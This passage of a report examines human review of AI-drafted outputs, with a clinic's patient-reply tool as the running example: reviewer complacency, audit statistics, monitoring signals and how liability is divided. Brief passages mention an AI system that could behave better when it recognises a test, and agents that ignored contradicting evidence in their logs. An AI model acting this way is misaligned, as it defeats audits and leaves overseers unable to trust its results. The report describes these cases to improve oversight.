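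Trust in the system reduces effort too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more automation failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Paying reviewers for accuracy is a weak remedy, because when the AI is rarely wrong, a reviewer who approves everything would still be right almost every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

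### How much checking is worth the time

Even a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improved. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, published in October, models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking a draft. The model assumes that:

- each draft has at most one defect that matters, and there are no false alarms
- the chance of not yet having found a defect shrinks exponentially with checking time
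- a missed defect costs more to deal with later than it costs to repair now
- the worker knows the tool's error rate and minimises total time, including time that other people lose later

Below some error rate, checking takes more time than it saves. That threshold equals the average time needed to find a defect, divided by the extra cost of missing one. In Lijo's example a defect takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Applying the formulas to four error rates gives these results:

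| Drafts that are wrong | Checking time per draft | Share of errors caught | Drafts sent with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

Between 30% and 0.85%, a better tool saves the worker time but doesn't protect the recipient any better. Making drafts easier to check does improve quality, because it lowers the threshold. For example, if the drafting tool displayed the diagnoses relevant to each drug, fewer bad drafts would get through even with the same underlying model.

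The escape rate is constant under the assumed search pattern, but changes if detection follows a different curve. A more robust result is that a worker who overrates the tool works faster but misses more errors. With the example's numbers, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with them. This holds if the true rate is above 8.5%.

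Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked briefs containing nine financial figures each. One figure was wrong in 30% of the briefs. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figure through. When told the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with an error. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer nearly always checked all the figures or none, whereas the model predicts gradual adjustment, and a full check caught every error. The experiment therefore could not test the constant escape rate. It also involved no people, but it suggests that a provider who quotes an inflated accuracy figure could weaken the review its customers rely on. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the related argument that whether a better AI improves joint results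 with human workers depends on how those workers misjudge its ability.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

If one doctor misses too many errors, the clinic could add a pharmacist. If each catches 60% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that half the errors are easy, and each reviewer catches 90% of those, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 30%. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all errors. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce this to about 17%, still slightly worse than the 16% that two independent reviewers would miss. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly flag 5% of correct drafts would together flag almost 10% of them.

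In practice, how often two looks miss the same target depends on the task. In one visual-search experiment, people who saw the same display twice missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%), according to *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*. But in a search for a T among Ls, missing a target once barely changed the chance of missing it again, as Wolfe and Choi (2025) recount in *Error-prone states in visual search*. A second look therefore helps much more in the letter task.

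Rarity can also push every reviewer's errors in the same direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed students' judgements of whether blood-cell images showed cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images on average, and majority votes of seven students missed slightly more. Voting helps catch rare cases only if the typical voter is right about them more often than not. Stopping a draft when any reviewer objects avoids this problem but causes more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which having two people search together did not help. Short bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms.

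A second check is most useful when it catches errors the first tends to miss. An AI model could do the second check, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI models checking clinical notes were especially poor at noticing omissions, and that five kinds of remedy failed to make them usable for this. The physicians in the earlier planted-error study missed omissions and factual errors at similar rates, though on a different task. An AI checker might therefore catch a wrong dose in a draft but pass a reply that leaves out the warning about kidneys.

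Access to different information matters at least as much, as a November 2026 simulation of US food benefits illustrates. From October 2027, states that overpay or underpay by 6% or more of total benefits in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) must pay part of the cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used official audit records to compare three ways of rechecking cases before payment. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases and staff search the riskiest. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the combined method, staff check the flags first and then search cases that have none.

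| Assumption | Searching one part of a case | Checking one AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a real error | 50% | 80% |

The simulation also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and that 80% of its flags are real errors. Of the 27 states and districts that started at or above 6%, combined review brought 26 below the threshold, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, the typical cost of risk-based review was about seven times that of combined review.

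No AI read a case file in this study. The simulation assumes that checking an AI flag is quicker than a human search and more likely to lead to a correction, so part of the saving is built in. The advantage held under many changes to the assumptions, but the number of places where only AI-based review succeeded varied more, from 14 to 27 depending on which errors leave a trace in the file. A language model cannot flag wages from a job that the applicant never mentioned. The simulation gives a human search the same 50% chance of correcting such an error as any other, which looks generous unless the reviewer contacts the applicant or an employer.

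### What one clinic sees and what the software firm sees

Some failures are too rare for any single deployer to recognise. Suppose a fault spoils one draft in 2,000 and each clinic handles 1,000 drafts a year. About 61% of clinics will have no cases that year, since (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61. Another 30% will have exactly one, which they could easily take for a fluke.

A software firm with 100 such clinics can expect 50 cases a year among 100,000 drafts. If the clinics report 10% of them, the firm hears of about five, perhaps enough to reveal a pattern. If they report only 1%, the firm expects an average of 0.5 reports a year and has a 61% chance of receiving none, so it is no more likely to detect the problem than a single clinic. These rates are invented, but they show that the benefit of pooling cases depends on how many the clinics report.

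Someone at the firm must also notice that the five reports have the same cause, though they may describe different drugs and patients. If 3% of all drafts are wrong and clinics report a tenth of each kind of error, those five are among about 300 reports the firm receives a year.

Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the fault occurs only at two clinics that retrieve just the latest visit, and it spoils 2.5% of their drafts, each clinic has about 25 bad drafts a year and a fair chance of noticing. The firm's average is still one bad draft in 2,000, the same as if the fault were spread evenly, so the firm needs to know which clinics use which settings.

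Even with complete logs, the firm would not know what happened to the patient who took the ibuprofen. She might go to a hospital whose staff don't know about the drafting tool, and the clinic might not learn of her admission until weeks later.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, identifies similar gaps. It draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The obstacles it describes include logs scattered across different parts of a system and poor sharing of information about data, model components and incidents. Tests before release cannot fill these gaps, because they mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The report collects experts' views and does not measure how common each obstacle is.

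### Five signals and what each misses

| Signal | Who usually has it | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System logs | Provider, deployer or both | What the system received and produced | Whether the output was right |
| Overrides | Deployer | Outputs that a reviewer changed or rejected | Errors that the reviewer approved |
| Complaints | Deployer | Problems that users or patients noticed | Errors that looked plausible to them |
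| Later outcomes | Often another organisation | Harm that nobody suspected at the time | Errors caught in time, and often the cause of the harm |
| Audited samples | Whoever runs the audit | An estimate of the overall error rate | Very rare failures, and errors that the auditor also misses |

Override rates are easy to count, but they don't separate caught errors from wrongly flagged drafts. The doctor who caught 100 of 300 errors and flagged 485 correct drafts overrode the tool 585 times. A colleague who caught 270 errors and flagged 315 correct drafts would also have 585 overrides. A dashboard of overrides would give them the same score, although the first doctor sends 200 bad drafts to patients and the second sends 30.

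Records of a reviewer's clicks and approvals have the same weakness, because they can show that she was busy but not that she checked the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success in finding defects varied widely.

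The content of system logs can reveal more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model examine logs from 95 failed agent runs. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An independent monitor might have stopped some of these runs, but it would also raise false alarms on successful runs that contain similar contradictions. The study does not show how common such contradictions are in successful runs, because it examined only failed ones. The final output can also mislead. In 45% of one set of 58 failed runs, a content filter crashed the system and the surrounding software issued an answer that no agent had written.

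Later outcomes measure what matters more directly, but they take longer to arrive. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for using statistical tests that need few confirmed outcomes, and for testing changes in the incoming data separately from declines in performance. The software firm could quickly notice that messages from older patients had doubled, but it would need some checked drafts to know whether the tool handles those messages badly. According to a review the paper cites, only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

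### How many clean audits justify dropping review

Auditing a sample can reveal errors that the doctor, the patient and the complaints staff all missed. Auditors can also plant known errors, as Evans and colleagues suggest for routine quality checks in screening, to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. A clinic that wants to stop reviewing drafts needs a random sample to measure how often the system is wrong.

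If an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Finding no errors in 300 drafts therefore supports a claim that the rate is under 1%, because if 1% of drafts were wrong, 300 in a row would be error-free only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A single error among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. To support a claim of under 0.1%, the clinic needs about 3,000 drafts with no errors.

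The acceptable error rate depends on how serious an error would be. In Lijo's example, where checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, a worker would need 352 audits that find no errors before dropping review. Advice that could put someone in hospital calls for a much lower limit, and so for many more audits.

The 3/*n* rule also holds only if the auditor catches every error in the sample. If the auditor, like the doctor, catches only one error in three, 300 clean audits support a claim that the error rate is under 3%, rather than under 1%. The auditor therefore needs more time or better information than the reviewer had, such as the full medical record or a note of what happened to the patient.

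deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, sets out further limits in a mathematical analysis supported by synthetic data. A clean audit applies to one fixed configuration and one mix of cases, so a new model version or a different group of patients calls for a fresh audit. Repeating the audit creates its own risk, because a system with an unacceptable error rate may eventually pass by luck. If such a system has a 5% chance of passing each time, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A deployer that chooses the cases can also make success likelier by leaving out difficult ones. To prevent this, and to stop a system from behaving better when it recognises a test, deVadoss proposes that auditors choose a random sample of live cases in advance and keep the selection secret until afterwards.

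A good overall result is weak evidence about small groups. If kidney patients send 1% of the messages, a random sample of 300 drafts will include about three for them. Finding 300 such drafts by random sampling would take roughly 30,000 audits. The clinic can select those drafts directly because it has the diagnoses, but the software firm may not be able to.

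## Arguments about who should carry which duty

The EU AI Act gives most duties to providers and fewer to deployers, but doctors' organisations, regulators and researchers disagree about whether this division is right. Their arguments mostly draw on four principles, which would place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, whoever controls its cause, whoever knows about the risk, or whoever profits from the system.

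### Four principles and one wrong draft

Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. In the clinic example, the least-cost avoider depends on how many clinics use the tool. Suppose an engineer at the software firm needs 200 hours to build a check that compares every drug in a draft with the patient's diagnoses. Doctors could catch the same errors by spending another 20 seconds on each draft, or about 5.6 hours a year at a clinic with 1,000 drafts. If ten clinics use the tool, their doctors spend about 56 extra hours a year, so careful reading takes less time at first, but the check would save time overall within four years. If 100 clinics use it, the doctors spend about 556 extra hours a year, so the firm is the least-cost avoider from the start. These figures are invented and leave out maintenance of the check.

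The other principles may support assigning the duty to a different party. Suppose the ibuprofen draft was wrong because the clinic had set the tool to retrieve only the latest visit.

| Principle | Who should act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Software firm | One warning on the settings screen would reach every clinic |
| Control | Clinic | It chose the setting |
| Knowledge | Firm and clinic | The firm knows what the setting leaves out, and the clinic knows how many of its patients have long-term illnesses |
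| Profit | Model company, firm and clinic | Two of them earn fees and the third saves doctors' time |

Often one party has the knowledge and another has the control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* discusses an argument by the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both at the same time. A duty to report errors would help by passing a doctor's knowledge to a supplier who can use it.

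Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the social cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. They add that the law has no tool to enforce this duty. The profit principle is mainly about who should pay, and it gives little guidance on how to divide the work.

### The case for providers

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. In a brief on state legislation, the AMA (2024) points out that many, if not most, of the steps that prevent harm happen before a doctor uses the tool. By the time the doctor opens the ibuprofen draft, the software firm has chosen a model, decided which parts of the record the tool retrieves, and tested the result. The firm can also compare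 reports from many clinics, and one fix can protect patients at all of them.

The AMA concludes that doctors should not be liable for an AI tool's performance unless they knew, or had reason to know, of concerns about its quality and safety. *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), a resolution a member put to the AMA, reprints this policy. The policy also assigns liability in two situations where someone has made errors harder to prevent. If an organisation requires staff to use an AI system and this stops them from reducing the risk, the organisation should bear all the liability. If a contract forbids customers to discuss flaws or patient harm, whoever initiates or enforces that clause should be liable for any harm.

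The AMA says developers must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis if their AI is autonomous and does screening, diagnosis or treatment. The clinic's tool only drafts replies for a doctor to approve, so this rule may not cover it. A separate clause on misinformation applies almost the same words to developers of AI systems in general, but it refers back to the narrower rule, so it is unclear whether the AMA thinks the developer of a drafting tool must accept liability.

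In May 2024, the US health department's Office for Civil Rights issued a rule against discrimination in health care. It rejected suggestions that developers share liability with the health care organisations the rule covers.

The main objection is that a provider can't prevent every problem with its product, since the clinic controls the doctor's workload and the patients' records. If the provider paid for every error, the clinic would also have less financial reason to give the doctor enough time.

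A defender of the AMA's position could reply that it never asked for providers to pay for everything. Doctors must still give each AI-written message a final review, and they lose their protection once they have reason to know of a problem. A clinic that forces the tool on its doctors can become liable too. This answers much of the objection, but the "reason to know" condition could reward clinics for not looking for errors, because a clinic that collects no information about them gives its doctors little reason to know of any. The AMA also has an interest in limiting doctors' liability.

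### The case for deployers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the context in which people use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may read like any other message about an urgent deadline, because the harmful part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could prevent phishing only by refusing to write ordinary emails as well, so they think defences such as email scanners work better.

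The ibuprofen draft is similar. The same advice would suit many other people, and a model without this patient's diagnosis cannot distinguish her from them. The model company could make its model refuse all questions about painkillers, but then it would not help patients with those questions even if they could safely take the drugs. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* records a general complaint about regulating models, that restrictions can block productive uses while doing little to prevent harm. The clinic has the patient's record and can call her, so it can judge whether the advice suits her.

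According to *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they explicitly leave out overreliance on flawed medical advice. They do not say that deployers should carry most duties. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, comes closer to that position in a comment quoted in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), published by the US government agency NTIA. The think tank urged regulators to focus on the operators of algorithms because operators make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. NTIA instead concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable.

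But some faults don't depend on context. If the model recommends ibuprofen even when given the kidney diagnosis, every clinic has the same problem, and it would be wasteful for each to discover it separately. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, saying that studying models makes sense when the harm comes from people relying on bad medical advice.

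The deployers' side answers that the clinic still chooses whether to buy the tool. If the clinic had to pay for errors, it would ask for test results on kidney patients and refuse to buy without them. That could work for a large hospital group, but it is less convincing for a small clinic, which may have few suppliers to choose from and no influence on the model company. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) add in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that a product built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another. So the software firm may be unable to switch models even if the clinic asks it to.

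### The doctor as a moral crumple zone

In medicine, making the deployer responsible can mean making the doctor responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US bodies that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) treats AI like any other medical tool, saying that the doctor is "ultimately responsible" for its use and should be accountable for any harm. The guidance concerns professional discipline, not whether the doctor or the clinic must pay damages.

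The FSMB starts from the doctor's duty to use her own judgement. If she follows an AI recommendation, she should be able to explain why. Following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. On this view, a doctor who approves AI drafts without reading them fails her patients even when every draft is correct. If she departs from a recommendation, she should record her reasons and be ready to defend them.

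The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can go wrong with such a rule. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The doctor fits this description if she has forty drafts to clear between appointments and cannot see which parts of the record the tool retrieved. She made the final decision under conditions set mostly by other people.

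Giving reviewers formal authority to reject an output does not ensure that they will use it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data-protection authority for EU institutions, warns that reviewers may be reluctant to override a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. The report also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automated control system sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots had too little information and training, and they struggled to override the system in an emergency. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An inquiry that looked only at the pilots' actions would have missed Boeing's decisions about training and design.

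Blaming the reviewer can also stop error feedback. If a clinic concludes that a doctor was careless in approving an AI draft, it may retrain her and close the case without telling the software firm that its tool missed the diagnosis. A doctor who expects blame also has good reason not to mention faulty drafts she nearly approved.

In the FSMB's defence, state medical boards can discipline doctors but cannot directly regulate AI tools or discipline the firms that make them. The FSMB says that a doctor's accountability should vary with the tool's function and risk. It also wants hospitals to give doctors training and performance reports, and developers to design tools that medical boards can audit. But doctors can still end up with most of the blame, even if nobody intended it, because each regulator acts only against the people it has power over.

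The rule also applies only when a physician is involved. In 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup on regulating AI tools used in medicine, particularly those that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026).

### Treating oversight as unproven

Some critics think the law should stop treating human oversight as a safeguard without evidence that it works. Ben Green made this case about government algorithms in 2022, arguing that people are often unable to do what oversight rules require and that the rules then give faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their planned form of oversight is effective before they adopt an algorithm.

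The EDPS counts oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. It says that adding a human does not by itself ensure better decisions, and that nobody should use that human to deflect accountability. If reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. The clinic would then ask whether the tool would be safe if it sent every draft by itself. Under California's notice law, by contrast, a doctor's review counts whether or not it catches anything.

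Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight of AI agents is essential, but that the presence of an overseer does not make it reliable. Software companies tell users to double-check outputs but give them almost none of the means to do so, which leaves nearly the whole burden on users. Long use of AI may also weaken the skills that checking requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. As a system does more, its operators get less practice and are less prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could affect later models if developers train them on the approvals of inattentive users.

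One proposal divides the work of supporting human overseers between developers and deployers. Developers would add pauses at important points and design interfaces that help people understand what the agent is doing. Deployers would teach overseers to recognise fatigue, rotate them between tasks, and help them preserve their professional skills. In a clinic, for example, the software firm might make the doctor confirm any drug that conflicts with a diagnosis, and the clinic might have her write some replies without the tool.

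A critic could object that demanding proof is too strict. A small clinic may not have the time and money to measure a catch rate, and a doctor who catches a third of wrong drafts still protects those patients. If a regulator gave the clinic no credit for unproven review, the clinic might drop it.

A regulator that demands proof could still make review compulsory, but refuse to count that review as a reason to approve the tool or excuse the provider. If the tool writes 300 wrong drafts and the clinic has shown that its doctors catch about 100 of them, the clinic could count on those 100 and would have to plan for the other 200. It would need to repeat the measurement when workloads or the tool changed. That seems a reasonable rule for dangerous uses, but it doesn't set a minimum catch rate, and neither does the EDPS's definition of effectiveness.

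### Sharing duties and information

Many writers want each party to carry the duties it is best placed to carry, rather than assigning them all to either providers or deployers. Each party then needs information from the others. Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommends that regulators require mechanisms that carry critical information along the supply chain and let people seek redress from organisations further up or down it. Brown notes that a small business selling directly to customers may lack the power or access to deal with every risk, so it needs a way to pass problems up to the supplier who can fix them. The NTIA wants developers to describe intended uses to deployers, and deployers to report actual effects back to developers.

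Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm, which helps to make "shared responsibility" more specific. Applied to the ibuprofen draft, they might look like this:

- **Recourse** halts the harm. The clinic phones the patient and tells her to stop taking the drug.
- **Repair** corrects it. The clinic treats her and sends her the right advice.
- **Reparation** compensates her. The software firm or the clinic pays.
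- **Prevention** reduces the harm before it happens. The firm adds a drug check, or the clinic changes its setting.

Only the clinic using the AI system can phone the patient today, but it can't protect patients at other clinics, which the firm providing the system can do. Making only one of them responsible would probably leave some of this undone.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The deployer would remain primarily responsible to the regulator. The paper cites British rules on outsourcing by financial firms as a partial model. Under those rules, a bank must ensure that its service provider discloses important developments, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to data and premises. Although the duty formally falls on the bank,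 outsourcing companies responded by offering contract terms designed for financial customers. Microsoft funded the research, and keeping deployers primarily responsible would suit a large supplier, though the paper also argues for extending regulation to suppliers.

When parties share a duty and several of them contribute to a failure, each can blame the others, a weakness often called the problem of many hands. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) similarly argues that quality control and legal liability become harder when several organisations develop a system together.

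Duties to share information can also discourage people from collecting it. A company that monitors its system closely produces evidence that it knew about a fault, while a company that barely monitors can plausibly say it did not know. Evidence of a fault may also count against the company under several laws. For example, a bank that discovered bias while monitoring for its financial regulator might also have to answer for breaches of data-protection law and the AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar incentive in testing for misuse, where a developer may prefer not to discover a danger it cannot remove.

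Supporters of sharing can answer that the law could name a specific duty for each party and treat those who report their own failures more leniently. The UK's data-protection regulator already says it takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond to a breach. Leniency makes it less risky to admit a failure, but the clinic may still doubt that reporting is worth its time, particularly if others get most of the benefit.

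### Why both parties may do nothing

Suppose the software firm and the clinic can each spend 6 on a precaution that cuts the expected loss from wrong drafts by 10. The firm would build a drug check, and the clinic would give its doctor more time. If both act, they spend 12 to cut the expected loss by 20, a net gain of 8.

Now suppose they split all losses equally. A precaution would cost the firm 6 and save 10, but the firm would keep only 5 of that saving. The clinic faces the same calculation, so neither acts, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both acted. Economists call this free-riding, because each would like to benefit from the other's precaution without paying for its own.

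An unequal split does not solve the problem. A party will act only if it bears more than 60% of the loss (6 of the 10), and two parties cannot both bear that much.

| Rule | Who acts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and clinic split losses equally | Nobody | 0 |
| Firm bears all losses | Firm | 4 |
| Clinic bears all losses | Clinic | 4 |
| Each pays the full loss | Both | 8 |
| Firm bears all losses and pays the clinic to act | Both | 8, minus the cost of the contract |
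| Law requires both precautions and enforcement works | Both | 8, minus the cost of enforcement |

Making each party pay the full loss gives both the right incentive, but ordinary liability law rarely does this. A patient may be able to claim the whole amount from the firm, but if the firm then recovers half from the clinic, each pays only half. To keep the incentive, the state would have to add a fine to the compensation. Together, the two parties would then pay twice the loss, which might bankrupt a small firm or deter a clinic from using a helpful tool. It would also give both a strong reason to hide errors.

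A contract can achieve the same result without doubling the bill. If the firm bears all losses, the clinic's precaution is worth 10 to the firm and costs the clinic 6. The firm could pay the clinic 8, and each would gain 2. But the firm has to know that the clinic is taking the precaution. It can count the doctor's approvals, but it can't easily tell whether she read the drafts. A dominant firm could also use its bargaining power to shift all losses to the clinic by contract, and then it would build the drug check only if the clinic paid for it.

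A legal duty works if breaking it costs more than complying. Under an equal split, each party spends 6 to act and gets back 5, a net loss of 1. An expected fine slightly above 1 is enough to outweigh that loss, such as a fine of 20 with a 6% chance of being caught. This assumes that an inspector can tell a real precaution from paperwork. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that the AI Act falls short here because detailed process rules tend to turn compliance into box-ticking.

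The regulator also has to know how the precautions interact. If the drug check and the extra reading time mostly catch the same errors, together they might save only 12, which is what they cost. Requiring both would then gain nothing, while requiring either one alone would gain 4.

Error feedback is a different problem, because a fault gets fixed only if the clinic reports it and the firm acts on the report. Suppose the report costs the clinic 6, the repair costs the firm 6, and doing both saves 20. With one clinic and an equal split of the savings, each party spends 6 and gets back 10, as long as the other does its part. Both are willing to act, but a clinic that never hears back from the firm will probably stop reporting.

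Even that arrangement fails with 100 clinics. If the firm bears half the losses and the clinics share the other half equally, a clinic that reports an error spends 6 and gets back 0.1. The firm gains 10 from the repair and spends 6 on it, so it can offer at most 4 for the report, which isn't enough. If the firm bore all the losses, it would have 14 left after the repair and could pay the clinic 6. In this example, putting the losses on the provider produces more error reports, but only if the provider pays for them or makes them much cheaper to write.

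### Formal models of AI supply chains

Economists and computer scientists have built more detailed models of these incentives. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, published in October, studies one model company that supplies several competing firms. The model has four stages:

1. The model company decides how much to invest in safety.
2. It bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
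3. Each firm decides how much to add to the safety of its own version.
4. The firms compete for customers.

Investing in safety means collecting more training data, which makes accidents less likely, though each addition helps less than the one before. The model company's investment benefits every firm, while a firm's own investment benefits only that firm. Accidents cost the firms money through penalties or lost reputation, but they cost the model company nothing directly.

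Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so part of its gain comes at their expense. The model company may invest less than would maximise either the industry's profit or market welfare, which also includes the benefit to consumers, because it is paid through fees and bargaining leaves the firms with part of the value of its investment. Using the numbers from the earlier example, it would not spend 6 to achieve a saving of 10 if it could recover only half of that saving through higher fees.

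Making the AI provider liable for accidents leads to similar results in an extension of the formal model. This may be because the two parties bargain over the fee and can adjust it to reflect who pays for accidents. Fees in real contracts may adjust less easily.

In Tsoy's model, minimum safety standards raise investment whether they apply to the model company or to the firms. Strict standards also reduce profits, which could slow adoption or drive the model company out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. It also omits human reviewers and error reports, so it is more relevant to the software firm's choice between a safer and a less safe model than to the doctor's workload.

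*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an earlier model in which weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the specialists who adapt a general-purpose AI model. This could happen if the model company does less because the law now obliges its customers to make up the difference. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simplified cost function and its less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. Neither analysis uses data from real AI companies, so lawmakers can't yet tell which assumptions are more realistic. The warning applies to weak rules that leave out the model company, such as a law that required slightly more testing by software firms but placed no duties on the companies that supply their models.

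## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

Many arguments about responsibility depend on how many errors reviewers catch. A clinic's records seldom show this, since nobody logs an error that everyone missed. Researchers can measure it by planting errors, because they then know what each reviewer should have found.

A doctor who overlooks a mistake in an AI draft might have made the same mistake writing the reply herself, so counting missed errors does not show that the drafts misled doctors. Researchers also have to compare these doctors with doctors who had no draft, and several well-known experiments do not. Others compare wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so the difference they measure combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

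### Drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the clinic's situation. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore-Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each doctor got 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

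- a misspelled drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. On average, a doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Afterwards 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

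For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent it unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed the error, between four and eight must have edited the draft and left the mistake in. A clinic's log would record those replies as edited, which a manager might take as a sign of careful review.

The experiment had no group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show that the drafts caused the misses. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's symptoms for a stomach bug without seeing a draft. The experiment does measure how well a doctor's approval filters out errors, and here most of them got through. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate among similar doctors could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Four errors are also a small sample of the ways a draft can go wrong.

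### Wrong advice on images and diagnoses

An older experiment on mammograms found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

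| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

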